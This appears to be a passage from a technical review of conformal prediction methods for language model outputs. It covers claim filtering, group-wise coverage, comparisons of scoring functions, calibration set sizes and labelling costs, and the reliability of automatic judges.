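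Cherian and colleagues look for the weights that keep the most claims after calibration. This is hard to optimise because changing the weights also changes the threshold. However, the quantile regression is a linear program, so a few calibration examples that lie exactly on the fitted function determine the threshold. As long as a small change in the weights leaves the same examples on the function, they can differentiate the threshold with respect to the weights. They also replace the abrupt choice between keeping and deleting a claim with a smooth curve, so that they can improve the weights by gradient descent. They do this on data that they don't reuse for calibration.

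They kept the group-aware threshold inside this optimisation to avoid uneven coverage. In a simulation, an earlier method that optimised the score for marginal coverage alone sometimes produced shorter prediction intervals, but had extremely poor coverage where the data were noisiest. With conditional boosting, coverage was close to the target throughout.

### Medical answers and biographies from GPT-3.5

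Cherian and colleagues tested both methods in 2024 on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now far out of date. The medical questions came from MedLFQA, a collection of several health datasets. With α = 10% and no false claims allowed, mean retention rose from 24% with the recurrence score alone to 39% with the learned score. Some of the gain could have come from using four scores instead of one, but learned weights also kept substantially more claims than an equal weighting of existing scores.

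With adaptive levels as well, most responses kept at least 70% of their claims, and the issued probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%, closely matching the measured success rates. The probabilities could not fall below 50% because the researchers restricted α(x) to between 10% and 50%. They used features for probability bands and for source datasets but not for combinations of the two, so the guarantee covered each band and each dataset separately.

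A claim counted as correct if GPT-3.5-Turbo judged that a reference answer supported it, and language models had written some of the reference answers. The match between issued and measured probabilities is therefore good evidence for the calibration method but weaker evidence about medical accuracy.

In the biography experiment, Cherian and colleagues grouped 8,516 people by how many views their Wikipedia pages had received in January 2023. Under the single threshold of conformal factuality, responses about little-known people were correct substantially less often than those about popular people. A threshold that depended on page views brought coverage close to the target in every group. It kept more claims about popular people than the single threshold did, and fewer about little-known people.

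The threshold in this test was a cubic function of page views, with no separate feature for each group, so the theorem did not guarantee the even coverage measured across groups. The rarest group, with fewer than 100 views, made up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies.

A biography counted as a success if it had no more than three false claims. Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three because their scores were worse at detecting errors in biographies than in medical answers. When they required zero false claims, the issued probability rarely exceeded 50%. Adapting the level keeps more text but can't make up for a score that doesn't separate true claims from false ones.

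### Seventy-seven overlapping groups

Liu and Wu (2024) tested more groups in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for biographies of 8,541 people and grouped the people by nationality, sex or gender, whether they played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how much information the database Wikidata held about them. Grouping by single attributes and by pairs of attributes gave 77 groups.

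One of their methods starts from the ordinary conformal threshold. It finds the group whose coverage is furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups, and replaces the threshold for every prompt in that group with one calculated for that group. It repeats this until the corrections stop helping. Another method adds group features to a quantile regression and leaves the new prompt out of the fit.

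Methods that ignored the groups met their targets overall, but in some settings their coverage within groups was off by an average of up to ten percentage points. Both group-aware methods reduced the average error across models, confidence scores and target levels. The table shows some results at a 90% target, as the distance from the target in percentage points.

| Model and method | Group | Without group information | With group information |
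|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, regression | Little Wikidata information | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral, regression | Little Wikidata information, North American | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama, repeated correction | North American, little Wikidata information | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama, repeated correction | Asia-Pacific, no IMDb entry | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The last row is one of several groups that got worse. Correcting one group also moves the threshold for examples it shares with other groups, and a group's calibration examples may not represent its test examples well. The errors are absolute distances, so they don't show whether a group had too many false claims or lost too much text.

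On a smaller dataset of 683 people, group information didn't improve conformal coverage. Liu and Wu suggest that 546 calibration biographies were too few to divide among the groups. Group information helped much more when they calibrated the probability of each claim separately. For Llama's recurrence scores, the worst group's typical calibration error fell from roughly 24 percentage points to 8. Sample size may explain this too, because the 8,541 Llama biographies contained 206,620 claims, so each group had many more labelled examples.

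### Adapting to topics without naming them

A user may not know a prompt's topic, or which topics matter. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* learns the adjustment from the wording of the prompt. A small neural network, trained on separate labelled prompts, uses a numerical summary of the prompt to predict how much uncertainty its claims can have before a false one is kept. The method divides each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, then applies one calibrated threshold. If the prediction is 0.40 for one prompt and 0.20 for another, a threshold of 1.1 keeps claims with uncertainty up to 0.44 in the first response and 0.22 in the second.

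The researchers tested this on eight topics with 300 responses each. The table shows results for Gemma-3 12B at an 80% target.

| Topic | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, adaptive | Claims removed, one threshold | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 81% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
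| Inventions | 86% | 80% | 88% | 83% |
| Books | 86% | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| Cities | 86% | 81% | 87% | 84% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 85% | 81% |

The average distance from the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9. Separate thresholds for each topic did slightly better, at 0.5, but they require knowing the topic. The method of Cherian and colleagues, given the topic labels, was off by 2.1 points because it was too conservative on all eight topics.

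The adaptive filter moved the deletions from some topics to others without reducing the total by much. Both filters removed about 81% of the true claims. Coverage for a given topic also varied more between random splits of the data with the adaptive filter than with one threshold. The proof guarantees only marginal coverage, whatever the quality of the neural network's predictions, so the even results across these eight topics may not hold for others.

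### Who chooses the groups, and what they cost

The guarantees cover only the groups chosen before calibration. Liu and Wu left out groups that made up less than 5% of the test set to keep them from distorting the results. This makes the averages more reliable but leaves the rarest groups untested. The available data also limit which groups can be chosen. Wikidata lists the nationality and profession of public figures, but a company has no such record for most questions its customers ask. Grouping by difficulty is harder still, because nobody can directly observe how difficult a question is for a model. Page views and disagreement between sampled responses are only rough substitutes.

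A group that wasn't specified has no coverage guarantee, even if it lies entirely within groups that have one. Suppose medical questions and questions on obscure subjects each have 90% coverage, and a fifth of each group is about obscure diseases. Coverage could be 60% for the questions about obscure diseases and 97.5% for the rest of each group, since 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 97.5% = 90%. Adding obscure diseases as a group would fix this, but each new group loosens the upper bound on coverage for all the others and requires its own labelled examples.

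Stronger guarantees also tend to produce less useful output. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that prediction sets from the method of Gibbs and colleagues were significantly larger than optimal, partly because of the method's stronger guarantee. For filtered text, a stronger guarantee means more deletion, especially on the topics the model knows least about. A biography of an obscure person is therefore shorter than one of a celebrity at the same promised accuracy. Level-adaptive prediction can keep the lengths similar, but the obscure person's biography then has a lower probability of being correct.

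## Experiments comparing the scores that decide set size

Stronger guarantees usually make the output less useful, but a better nonconformity score can make prediction sets smaller without weakening the guarantee. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, notes that set size depends heavily on the score and that few studies have compared scores, even for problems with fixed labels.

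### A useful score and a random one

Suppose a user samples 20 answers to each question, merges different wordings of the same answer and calibrates two scores on 99 questions at α = 20%. One score is one minus the share of samples that give the answer, and its threshold is 0.75, so it keeps answers that appear at least five times. The other score is a random number between 0 and 1. Its threshold is about 0.80, so it keeps each answer with a probability of about 80%. With invented samples, three new questions might give these sets:

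| Question | Answers (times sampled) | Kept by share | Kept at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra (16), Sydney (3), Melbourne (1) | Canberra | All three |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot (10), Jane Austen (6), Charlotte Brontë (2), Thomas Hardy (1), Elizabeth Gaskell (1) | Eliot, Austen | All except Hardy |
| When did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 (8), 1859 (5), 1867 (3), 1870 (2), 1879 (1), 1882 (1) | 1869, 1859 | All except 1867 and 1882 |

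If the samples always include the right answer, both scores keep it for at least 80% of questions, but the sets average 1.7 answers when the score is the share and 3.7 when it is a random number. As with multiple choice, a score that keeps nine out of ten candidates at α = 10% is no better than chance.

The sets depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score above would change the thresholds but not the sets. An overconfident model can therefore still produce small sets if right answers tend to score better than wrong ones, both within a question and across questions.

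### Scores from the model's probabilities

The simplest score for a whole answer is its sequence probability, adjusted for length. The sequence probability is the product of the model's probabilities for each word. The usual adjustment, length normalisation, takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, (p₁ × … × p_L)^(1/L), where L is the number of words.

However, normalisation can hide a doubtful word among easy ones. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 30%, the one-word answer "Sydney" scores 0.30. The answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.81 after normalisation if the first five words have a probability of 99% each.

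*TECP* (Xu, 2025) uses a score based on token entropy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next word. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33. Xu describes the score as an average, but the formula in the paper adds up the entropies, so ten words with 90–10 splits score worse than two with even splits. Xu also presents the method as suitable for models that expose only their text, but the formula requires the probability of every possible next word.

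*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers, removes duplicates and adds the reference answer if it is missing. It then feeds each candidate back to the model to get its sequence probability and applies a softmax to these probabilities. Each candidate's score is one minus its softmax value.

This last step makes the score depend heavily on the number of candidates. If the only candidates are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with sequence probabilities of 60%, 10% and 2%, their scores are 0.54, 0.72 and 0.74. But with ten candidates, even an answer with a probability of 100% scores 0.77, which is worse than Melbourne's score.

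Adding the reference answer during calibration gives every prompt a score, even when none of the model's samples is correct. But COPU also adds it for test prompts, and in real use nobody knows the reference answer. The measured coverage can therefore include answers that the model never produced.

### Scores from repeated samples

The share of samples that give an answer needs no access to probabilities, but it produces many ties. In the table above, Melbourne, Hardy and Gaskell each appear once in 20 samples. *API Is Enough* addresses this with a method called LofreeCP. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of 106 studies, give its score as

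s = −F + λ₁H − λ₂S.

F is the answer's share of the samples. H is the entropy of all the shares for that question, divided by the maximum possible entropy, and S is the answer's similarity in meaning to the most common answer. The user chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. H is 0.20 for the question about Australia and 0.41 for the one about *Middlemarch*, so Melbourne gets a better score than Hardy or Gaskell if all three have the same S. Hardy and Gaskell can get different scores if their S values differ.

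*API Is Enough* (2024) uses shares to rank answers rather than as precise probabilities. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence could take 9,604 samples.

ConU, from Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, groups the samples by meaning and also gives an answer credit for resembling the other groups. With K groups, its score is

U(y) = 1 − λF(y) − (1−λ) · (1/K) · Σ S(y, k)F(k),

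where the sum runs over the groups and λ sets the balance between the two kinds of credit. If λ is 0.5 and every pair of cities has a similarity of 0.7, Canberra scores 0.44, Sydney 0.80 and Melbourne 0.86. For calibration, ConU uses the score of the correct sample that is closest to the reference. Its authors report that coverage met the target with seven models on four datasets.

Similarity does not reliably indicate correctness. "Canberra" and "Sydney" have related meanings, so a wrong answer can score better because it resembles the right one, and the right answer can score better because it resembles a common mistake.

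### Comparisons on the same model and data

The COPU paper compares four methods on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. "Top-K" keeps the same number of answers for every question.

| Method | Coverage at 75% target | Average set size | Coverage at 70% target | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 76.6% | 5.32 | 72.3% | 2.46 |
| Conformal Language Modeling | 76.5% | 2.26 | 71.5% | 1.42 |
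| LofreeCP | 64.6% | 3.14 | 64.4% | 3.13 |
| COPU | 74.5% | 1.47 | 70.0% | 1.15 |

COPU has the smallest sets, but its coverage counts the reference answers that the researchers added. LofreeCP's coverage stays between 64% and 65% at every target from 68% to 75%. This suggests that its samples lacked the right answer for about 35% of questions, in which case no score could have reached these targets. Comparing these two methods therefore gives little evidence about which score ranks answers better.

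Xu compares token entropy with ConU on six open models, using ten samples per question from TriviaQA and CoQA. Xu reports that the error rate varied less between random splits with token entropy than with ConU, but gives set sizes only for token entropy. At α = 10%, the sets averaged between 8.95 and 9.02 of the ten samples for every model on both datasets. At α = 50%, they averaged close to five. A random score would give about the same sizes, though Xu takes their similarity across models as a sign that the method works regardless of the model.

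This is probably because Xu set the threshold using all the samples, a more cautious variant that the paper allows. About 90% of samples then fall within the threshold by construction, whichever score is used. The main version has a different problem. It uses every correct sample, so a question with ten correct samples counts ten times as much as a question with one, and easy questions largely determine the threshold. The rank argument doesn't apply because it requires one score per question.

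*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* makes a better-controlled comparison, applying six rules to the same 50 samples per question. Most start with the APS score, which here is the combined share of the answers ranked above a given one, and then raise the threshold for questions on which the samples disagree. The rules differ mainly in how heavily they weight disagreement between rewordings of the question and disagreement within one wording.

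This weighting made little difference. The paper's own rule, with a tuned weight, gave sets up to 4.5% smaller than a fixed weight did in nine of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. Over four random splits, both averaged about 2.21 answers per set.

However, this was a weak test of the scores, because the 90% target was above the sampling ceiling in most combinations, so the choice of score could make little difference. One exception suggests that scores can matter more when the target is closer to the ceiling. On AmbigInst, a dataset of ambiguous instructions, Ministral-3-8B had 85.9% coverage with several of the rules, but average set size ranged from 2.32 to 2.99. This was a single split with about 90 test questions.

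The sixth rule calibrates only on how common the top answer is. This doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the rule has no coverage guarantee, but its sets were often much smaller.

| Model and dataset | Coverage, tuned rule | Set size, tuned rule | Coverage, top-answer rule | Set size, top-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 81.1% | 1.82 | 77.8% | 1.02 |
| Ministral-3-8B, AmbigQA | 73.3% | 3.90 | 71.7% | 1.90 |
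| Ministral-3-8B, PopQA | 48.7% | 3.57 | 44.7% | 1.12 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, SimpleQA | 20.7% | 1.66 | 18.0% | 1.00 |

On PopQA, the tuned rule returned about three times as many answers, and its coverage was four percentage points higher. Many users would prefer the smaller sets, but because coverage differed, the sizes alone don't show which score is better.

### The case for scores without probabilities

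In a review published in *Philosophical Transactions A* in August 2026, Ashby and colleagues found that methods without access to probabilities produced smaller sets on average and came closer to their coverage targets than methods that used probabilities. According to the abstract, the gap was wider in open-ended generation. The researchers had expected scores based on probabilities to do better because these scores use more information about the model.

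Ashby and colleagues pooled results from separate papers instead of running the methods side by side. They matched the results by dataset and coverage target, but not by model, and they acknowledge that the studies also differ in data splits, sampling temperature and calibration set size. About 60% of the tasks had a fixed list of answers, and the reported averages combine these with open-ended tasks.

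LofreeCP's coverage can vary with the experimental setup. In the results the review uses, it stays close to a 70% target on TriviaQA, but in the COPU paper it misses the same target by more than five points. At a 90% target, COPU produces the smallest TriviaQA sets in the review. It uses probabilities, but it also benefits from the added reference answers.

Ashby and colleagues suggest that training models for chat makes their probabilities overconfident, while agreement between samples may come closer to measuring correctness. This is plausible, but overconfidence enlarges the sets only if it changes the order of the scores. A direct test would score the same samples both ways and compare set sizes at equal coverage.

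### Why reported set sizes can mislead

Xu counts each sample as an answer, COPU counts each distinct text, and the matchability paper counts each group of samples with the same meaning, so their average set sizes are not comparable. If the 16 samples that say "Canberra" use five different wordings, they are 16 answers by Xu's count, five by COPU's and one by the matchability paper's.

Grouping by meaning can also hide errors. If the grouping model puts 1869 and 1859 together, the set has one fewer answer, and the group may count as correct even if the user sees 1859. The matchability paper forms groups with a similarity cutoff of 0.7 and, for some checks, compares the reference with every answer in a group, not only its representative. A looser cutoff could make the sets smaller and coverage higher without any improvement in the score.

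Leaving out questions for which no sampled answer is correct also raises reported coverage. Xu leaves them out and reports coverage of 94% or more in most tests with a 90% target. The matchability paper keeps them, and its highest coverage on TriviaQA was 81%. The two papers use different models, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the gap.

Using the calibration data to choose a score weakens the coverage guarantee. Suppose a user tries ten equally good scores on 99 questions at α = 10% and keeps the one with the smallest sets. If the scores' thresholds vary independently, this choice favours a threshold that is too low by chance, and true coverage falls to about 85%. Coverage falls less with ten versions of one score, because their thresholds tend to be correlated. The matchability paper avoids the problem by using 40% of its questions to choose the weight, 30% to calibrate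 and 30% to test.

Even a real reduction in average set size can come from covering hard questions less often. *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) gives an example with a numerical outcome that is noisier for half of the inputs. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, a single threshold with 90% overall coverage gives intervals with an average length of 5.2. Covering both halves equally lowers this to 4.9. The shortest possible average is 4.8, but it requires 94% coverage in the quieter half and only 86% in the noisier one. LofreeCP's H term may have a similar effect, because it makes every answer to an uncertain question less likely to be included in the set.

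### Differences that recur across studies

When answers are short, scores that adapt to the question usually give smaller sets than choosing a fixed number of answers does. At a 75% target, Top-K's sets were more than twice the size of those from Conformal Language Modeling. Quach and colleagues had found a similar gap between FIRST-K and their MAX and SUM scores on TriviaQA, but not for longer outputs. In several studies, removing duplicates also made sets smaller, whichever score was used.

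Neither probabilities nor agreement among samples is consistently the better score. The two did about equally well in Yang and Liu's multiple-choice tests and in Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' abstention tests on TriviaQA, though agreement did better on longer answers. For most users, access to probabilities and the number of samples required are better reasons to choose between them. Agreement works with any model but requires many samples, while a probability score can use the samples the prediction set already needs.

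## Calculations of how much labelled data calibration needs

Every score needs labelled prompts to calibrate it. At α = 10%, nine labelled prompts are enough to compute a threshold, but making one system's coverage predictable takes about 1,000. To guarantee coverage for each topic, a user needs these numbers of labelled prompts per topic.

### The smallest calibration set that works

The calibrated threshold exists only if the error level α is at least 1/(n+1), where n is the number of labelled prompts. A 10% error level therefore needs at least 9 prompts, 5% needs 19 and 1% needs 99. With fewer, a claim filter has to delete every claim.

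When the calibration set is at or just above the minimum size, the threshold is the highest calibration score, as in Rehman and Yeh's tests with 30 questions and a 95% target. Their 90% target used the 28th smallest score, so the two thresholds were only two ranks apart.

The two-level guarantee needs more labelled prompts at minimum. If the threshold is the highest of n scores, true coverage is below 90% only when all n prompts come from the lowest-scoring 90% of prompts, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. Keeping this probability below δ = 10% takes at least 22 prompts, and keeping it below δ = 5% takes at least 29.

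### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

The same reasoning gives the full distribution of coverage. Imagine all future prompts in a line, from the lowest score to the highest. Coverage is the threshold's position along the line, and each calibration prompt is equally likely to land anywhere on it. Coverage therefore behaves like one of n random points between 0 and 1, counted from the bottom, and follows a beta distribution:

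coverage ~ Beta(n+1−l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋.

(The half-brackets here mean "round down".) Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vovk. It assumes independent prompts and scores without ties, though ties can only raise coverage. The standard deviation is roughly √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), so halving the spread takes four times as many prompts. At α = 10%, the law gives:

| Calibration prompts | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
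|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, since coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. Each prompt counts as one example, however many claims the output contains, so fifty biographies with 24 claims each provide 50 examples but require checking 1,200 claims.

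The marginal guarantee describes only the average column, which barely changes. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that this average would describe a hospital's experience only if the hospital recalibrated with fresh data before each round of use. In practice, a hospital would calibrate once and keep the threshold for many patients, so an unlucky calibration sample would affect all of them.

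Kladny and colleagues showed this by classifying images of colon tissue with a 90% coverage target. With ten calibration images, average coverage was above 90%, but 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, almost exactly as the beta law predicts. The shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration images.

Many experiments on language models average results over repeated splits, which hides this variation. Rehman and Yeh split the same 60 responses 100 times, and they note that these are not 100 independent runs.

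### A guarantee for each of 20 topics

Suppose a company wants 90% coverage within each of 20 topics and calibrates a separate threshold for each. It needs at least 9 labelled prompts per topic, or 180 in total. Following the advice to use 1,000 per topic would take 20,000.

With 50 prompts per topic, or 1,000 in total, each topic has an 11.2% chance of coverage below 85%. If the topics are independent, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the 20 falls that low. With 200 prompts per topic, or 4,000 in total, that chance drops to 26%. To be 95% confident that all 20 topics have at least 90% coverage, the company can divide δ by 20. It then needs at least 57 prompts per topic, or 1,140 in total, with each topic's threshold set at its highest score.

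Examples of rare topics also take longer to collect. If a topic makes up 1% of traffic, finding 50 examples means sorting through about 5,000 prompts. The company can avoid labelling them all by sorting prompts by topic first and labelling the same number from each, because each topic's threshold depends only on examples from that topic.

### What labelling costs

Published calibration sets range from tens of prompts to thousands. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 prompts at a time and labelled the claims themselves. Cherian and colleagues used 2,354 medical prompts and had a language model label the claims. Large sets are much easier to label with an automatic judge, but the guarantee then applies to the judge's labels, including any that are wrong.

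For example, a health insurer might have experts label answers to 1,300 prompts, using 1,000 to calibrate a claim filter with one threshold and 300 to audit it. The audit needs separate prompts because the threshold was chosen to make about 10% of the calibration prompts fail, so they can't provide an independent check. If 30 of the 300 audited responses contain a false claim, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 7% to 14%. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends the same division for classifiers with two possible labels, and also uses the audit to estimate other quantities, such as how often the system defers to a person.

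The times and costs below are assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Claims per response | 12 |
| Time to read the question and find a reference | 5 minutes |
| Time to check a claim | 2 minutes |
| Claims that a second expert also checks | 20% |
| Cost of an expert's time | $60 per hour |

Each prompt then takes 5 + 12 × 2 × 1.2 = 33.8 minutes. The 1,300 prompts take about 730 hours, or 21 weeks for one person working 35 hours a week, and cost $44,000. Calibrating 20 topics would take about 2,250 hours with 200 prompts per topic and more than 11,000 hours with 1,000. If each claim took four minutes instead of two, the original 1,300 prompts would take about 1,360 hours.

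The insurer could save some of this time by checking each calibration response's claims from the most confident down and stopping at the first false one, because only that claim's score affects the threshold. If 10% of claims are false and the score is no better than random, the insurer would check an average of about seven claims per response instead of 12. A good score saves less time because it ranks false claims near the end. The insurer also couldn't reuse the partial labels to calibrate a different score or to measure how many true claims the filter removes.

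For sets of sampled answers, calibrating on 1,000 prompts with a budget of 20 answers per prompt can require judging 20,000 answers, unless the method lets the judge stop at the first acceptable answer to each prompt.

### Making an honest promise with a small set

A user who can't get more labels can choose a more cautious threshold. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) use the beta law to find the lowest threshold with a two-level guarantee, meaning that its coverage reaches a chosen minimum with a chosen confidence. In their simulations of an engineering model with 100 calibration examples, about 46% of ordinary thresholds gave coverage below 90%, and about 10% gave coverage below 86%.

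For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, the corrected rule uses the 96th smallest of 100 scores instead of the 91st. This raises average coverage to 95%, which means larger sets or more deleted claims. With 1,000 examples, average coverage rises only to about 91.5%. The user can instead keep the ordinary threshold and, with 100 examples, be 95% confident of about 84.8% coverage.

The choice of statistical test also affects how much labelled data is needed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a betting game to test whether the error rate among released answers is below α. The player starts with a wealth of 1, which rises after each answer with a loss below α and falls after the others. If the true error rate is α or higher, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so reaching it is evidence that the rate is below α. At error targets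 below 20%, this test approved 80 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, compared with 51 for Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. Its advantage was largest when calibration data were scarce.

For yes-or-no labels, the exact binomial calculation needs less data than the betting test. With α and δ both at 10% and no errors in the calibration data, the binomial calculation needs 22 answers, the betting test at least 49 and Kotte's Hoeffding bound 150. Betting is more useful for graded losses, such as the share of fields that a model extracts wrongly.

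More labels can't make up for a weak model. Kotte shows that if a model's error rate is μ, any method that keeps the error rate among released answers to α must withhold at least (μ−α)/(1−α) of all answers. At μ = 42% and α = 10%, it must withhold at least 35.6%, even with a perfect score and unlimited calibration data. Labelling a small pilot set to estimate μ could save a user from paying for 1,000 labels on a system that would withhold too many answers.

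### Adding unlabelled data

Unlabelled prompts are usually plentiful. In *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) present SemiCP, a three-step method that estimates scores for these prompts so they can be added to the calibration set.

1. Score each unlabelled example as if the model's top answer were correct. These scores are too low on average, because the top answer is sometimes wrong.
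2. Find the labelled example whose top answer has the closest score, and calculate how much higher its correct answer scored. Add this difference to the unlabelled example's score.
3. Pool the estimated scores with the real ones and compute the threshold as usual.

Suppose an unlabelled image's top answer scores 0.30. The closest labelled image's top answer scores 0.29, but its correct answer scores 0.80. Adding the difference of 0.51 to 0.30 gives the unlabelled image an estimated score of 0.81.

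Zhou and colleagues tested SemiCP on image classification. It reduced the average distance between coverage and its target from 6.4 percentage points to 1.1 with ten labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. With 50 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled images, the distance fell from 3.3 points to 2.1 on average across ten models.

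SemiCP loses the exact coverage guarantee because its bound includes an error term that depends on how closely the estimated scores match the distribution of the real ones. Coverage can therefore fall below the target. All the information about the model's mistakes still comes from the few labelled examples, so if none of them is a confident mistake, the estimated scores won't reflect any. The method also needs a top answer from a fixed list, so using it on open text would require grouping answers by meaning first, and the image results don't show whether that would work.

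### Correcting cheap labels with expert ones

An automatic judge can label thousands of responses at little cost, and experts can then measure its errors on a small random sample. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the failure rate at each candidate threshold as

(judge's rate on the large set) + (experts' rate on the small set) − (judge's rate on the small set).

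Suppose the judge finds failures in 8% of 5,000 responses. On another 200 responses, the experts find failures in 11% and the judge in 9%. The corrected estimate is 8% + 11% − 9% = 10%. This estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, because the judge's bias appears in both of its rates and cancels. Einbinder and colleagues calculate an upper confidence limit and choose a threshold that keeps that limit below α, which gives a two-level guarantee. They assume that the labelled and unlabelled examples are independent draws from the same source.

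The judge's accuracy determines whether the method saves any expert labels. The variance of the estimate is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 5,000, plus the variance of its disagreements with the experts divided by 200. If the true failure rate is 10% and the judge disagrees with the experts on 4% of responses, equally often in each direction, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. With the 200 expert labels alone it would be 2.1 points, and reducing it to 1.5 would take about 410 expert labels. At this failure rate, if the judge disagrees with the experts on 9% of responses or more, as a judge that is right 90% of the time does, the estimate is no better than one from the expert labels alone.

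Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on image classification and on a language model that stops reading a text once it can classify it. They report that the results were less cautious and less variable when the predicted labels were reasonably accurate.

*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) filters machine-written training examples using a threshold on an easily computed quality score. Experts score a random subset of the examples, and those scores are used to calibrate the threshold. The remaining examples then don't need expert checks, but the method doesn't reduce the number of labels that calibration needs.

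### What forces recalibration

A threshold is valid only for the system that produced the calibration scores. In conformal factuality, a prompt's lowest safe threshold depends on the model that writes the response, the splitter that divides it into claims and the method that scores them. Changing any of these can change the distribution of the scores, even if users keep asking the same questions.

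| Change | What the user can keep | What the user has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New error level α | Responses, claims, labels and scores | The threshold |
| New scoring method | Responses, claims and labels | Scores and threshold |
| New claim splitter | Prompts, references and responses | Claims, labels, scores and threshold |
| New model version, system prompt or decoding setting | Prompts and references | Everything else |
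| New kind of prompt | Nothing, unless old prompts still represent part of the traffic | Everything |

Decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), can affect the scores even when the main response stays the same, because many scores depend on how often a claim recurs in extra samples. The scores can also change if a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name.

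For the health insurer, finding references takes only 5 of the 33.8 minutes per prompt, so a new model version would mean repeating about 620 of the original 730 hours of work. A spot check on 100 prompts would take about 48 hours but can only detect large changes. If ten of the 100 responses failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

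## Audits of the judges that label answers correct

Calibration uses the judge's labels. The guarantee therefore limits how often the judge would label an output incorrect, but the rate of real errors can be higher.

### How judge errors add to the error level

Every wrong output is either one that the judge would fault or one that it would pass. The judge faults at most a share α of all outputs, so

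P(the output is wrong) ≤ α + P(the output is wrong and the judge would pass it).

The bound is loose when the judge also rejects good outputs, because those rejections use up part of α without being real errors.

Suppose a claim filter runs at α = 10%, a typical response keeps eight claims, and each surviving claim independently has a 2% chance of being false and still passing the judge. The chance that a response contains at least one such claim is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, so the real failure rate can be as high as 25% instead of 10%. If the errors that the judge misses are also independent of those it catches, the rate is 23%. With 20 surviving claims, the chance of a missed error rises to 33%.

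The 2% has to apply to the claims that survive the filter. If one model supplies both the confidence scores and the labels, false claims that it scores highly will tend to survive the filter and also be labeled correct. An audit of unfiltered claims could then underestimate the judge's error rate on the surviving claims.

Real gaps can be about as large as the one in this example. In Liu, Qiao and colleagues' tests on database queries, human experts put one system's error rate at about twice its 10% target.

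### The judges in use

Each common type of judge makes mistakes in both directions, but only wrong passes can push the real failure rate above α.

| Judge | Example of a wrong rejection | Example of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "JFK" when the reference says "John F. Kennedy" | An answer that repeats an error in the reference |
| Word overlap | A good summary in different words | "Charles Darwin" when the reference says "Charles Dickens" |
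| Classifier of X-ray findings | A correct report that the classifier misreads | An error about something that its labels don't record |
| Human annotator | A true claim that the annotator can't find a source for | A plausible false claim that nobody looks up |
| Language model | A true claim that is newer than its training data | A common misconception that it also learned |

Exact match is usually too strict, which is safer than being too lenient. Word overlap is riskier, because a text that reverses a key fact can still score highly. In the *Conformal Language Modeling* experiments, a news summary needed a ROUGE-L score of only 0.35 to pass. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tried grading answers by exact match, by a word-overlap score of at least 0.5 and with a small language model, and based its main results on the language model.

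Human labels also need checking. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier crowdsourced work. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) reports that even on simple images of animals and vehicles, a single annotator disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators roughly 5% of the time.

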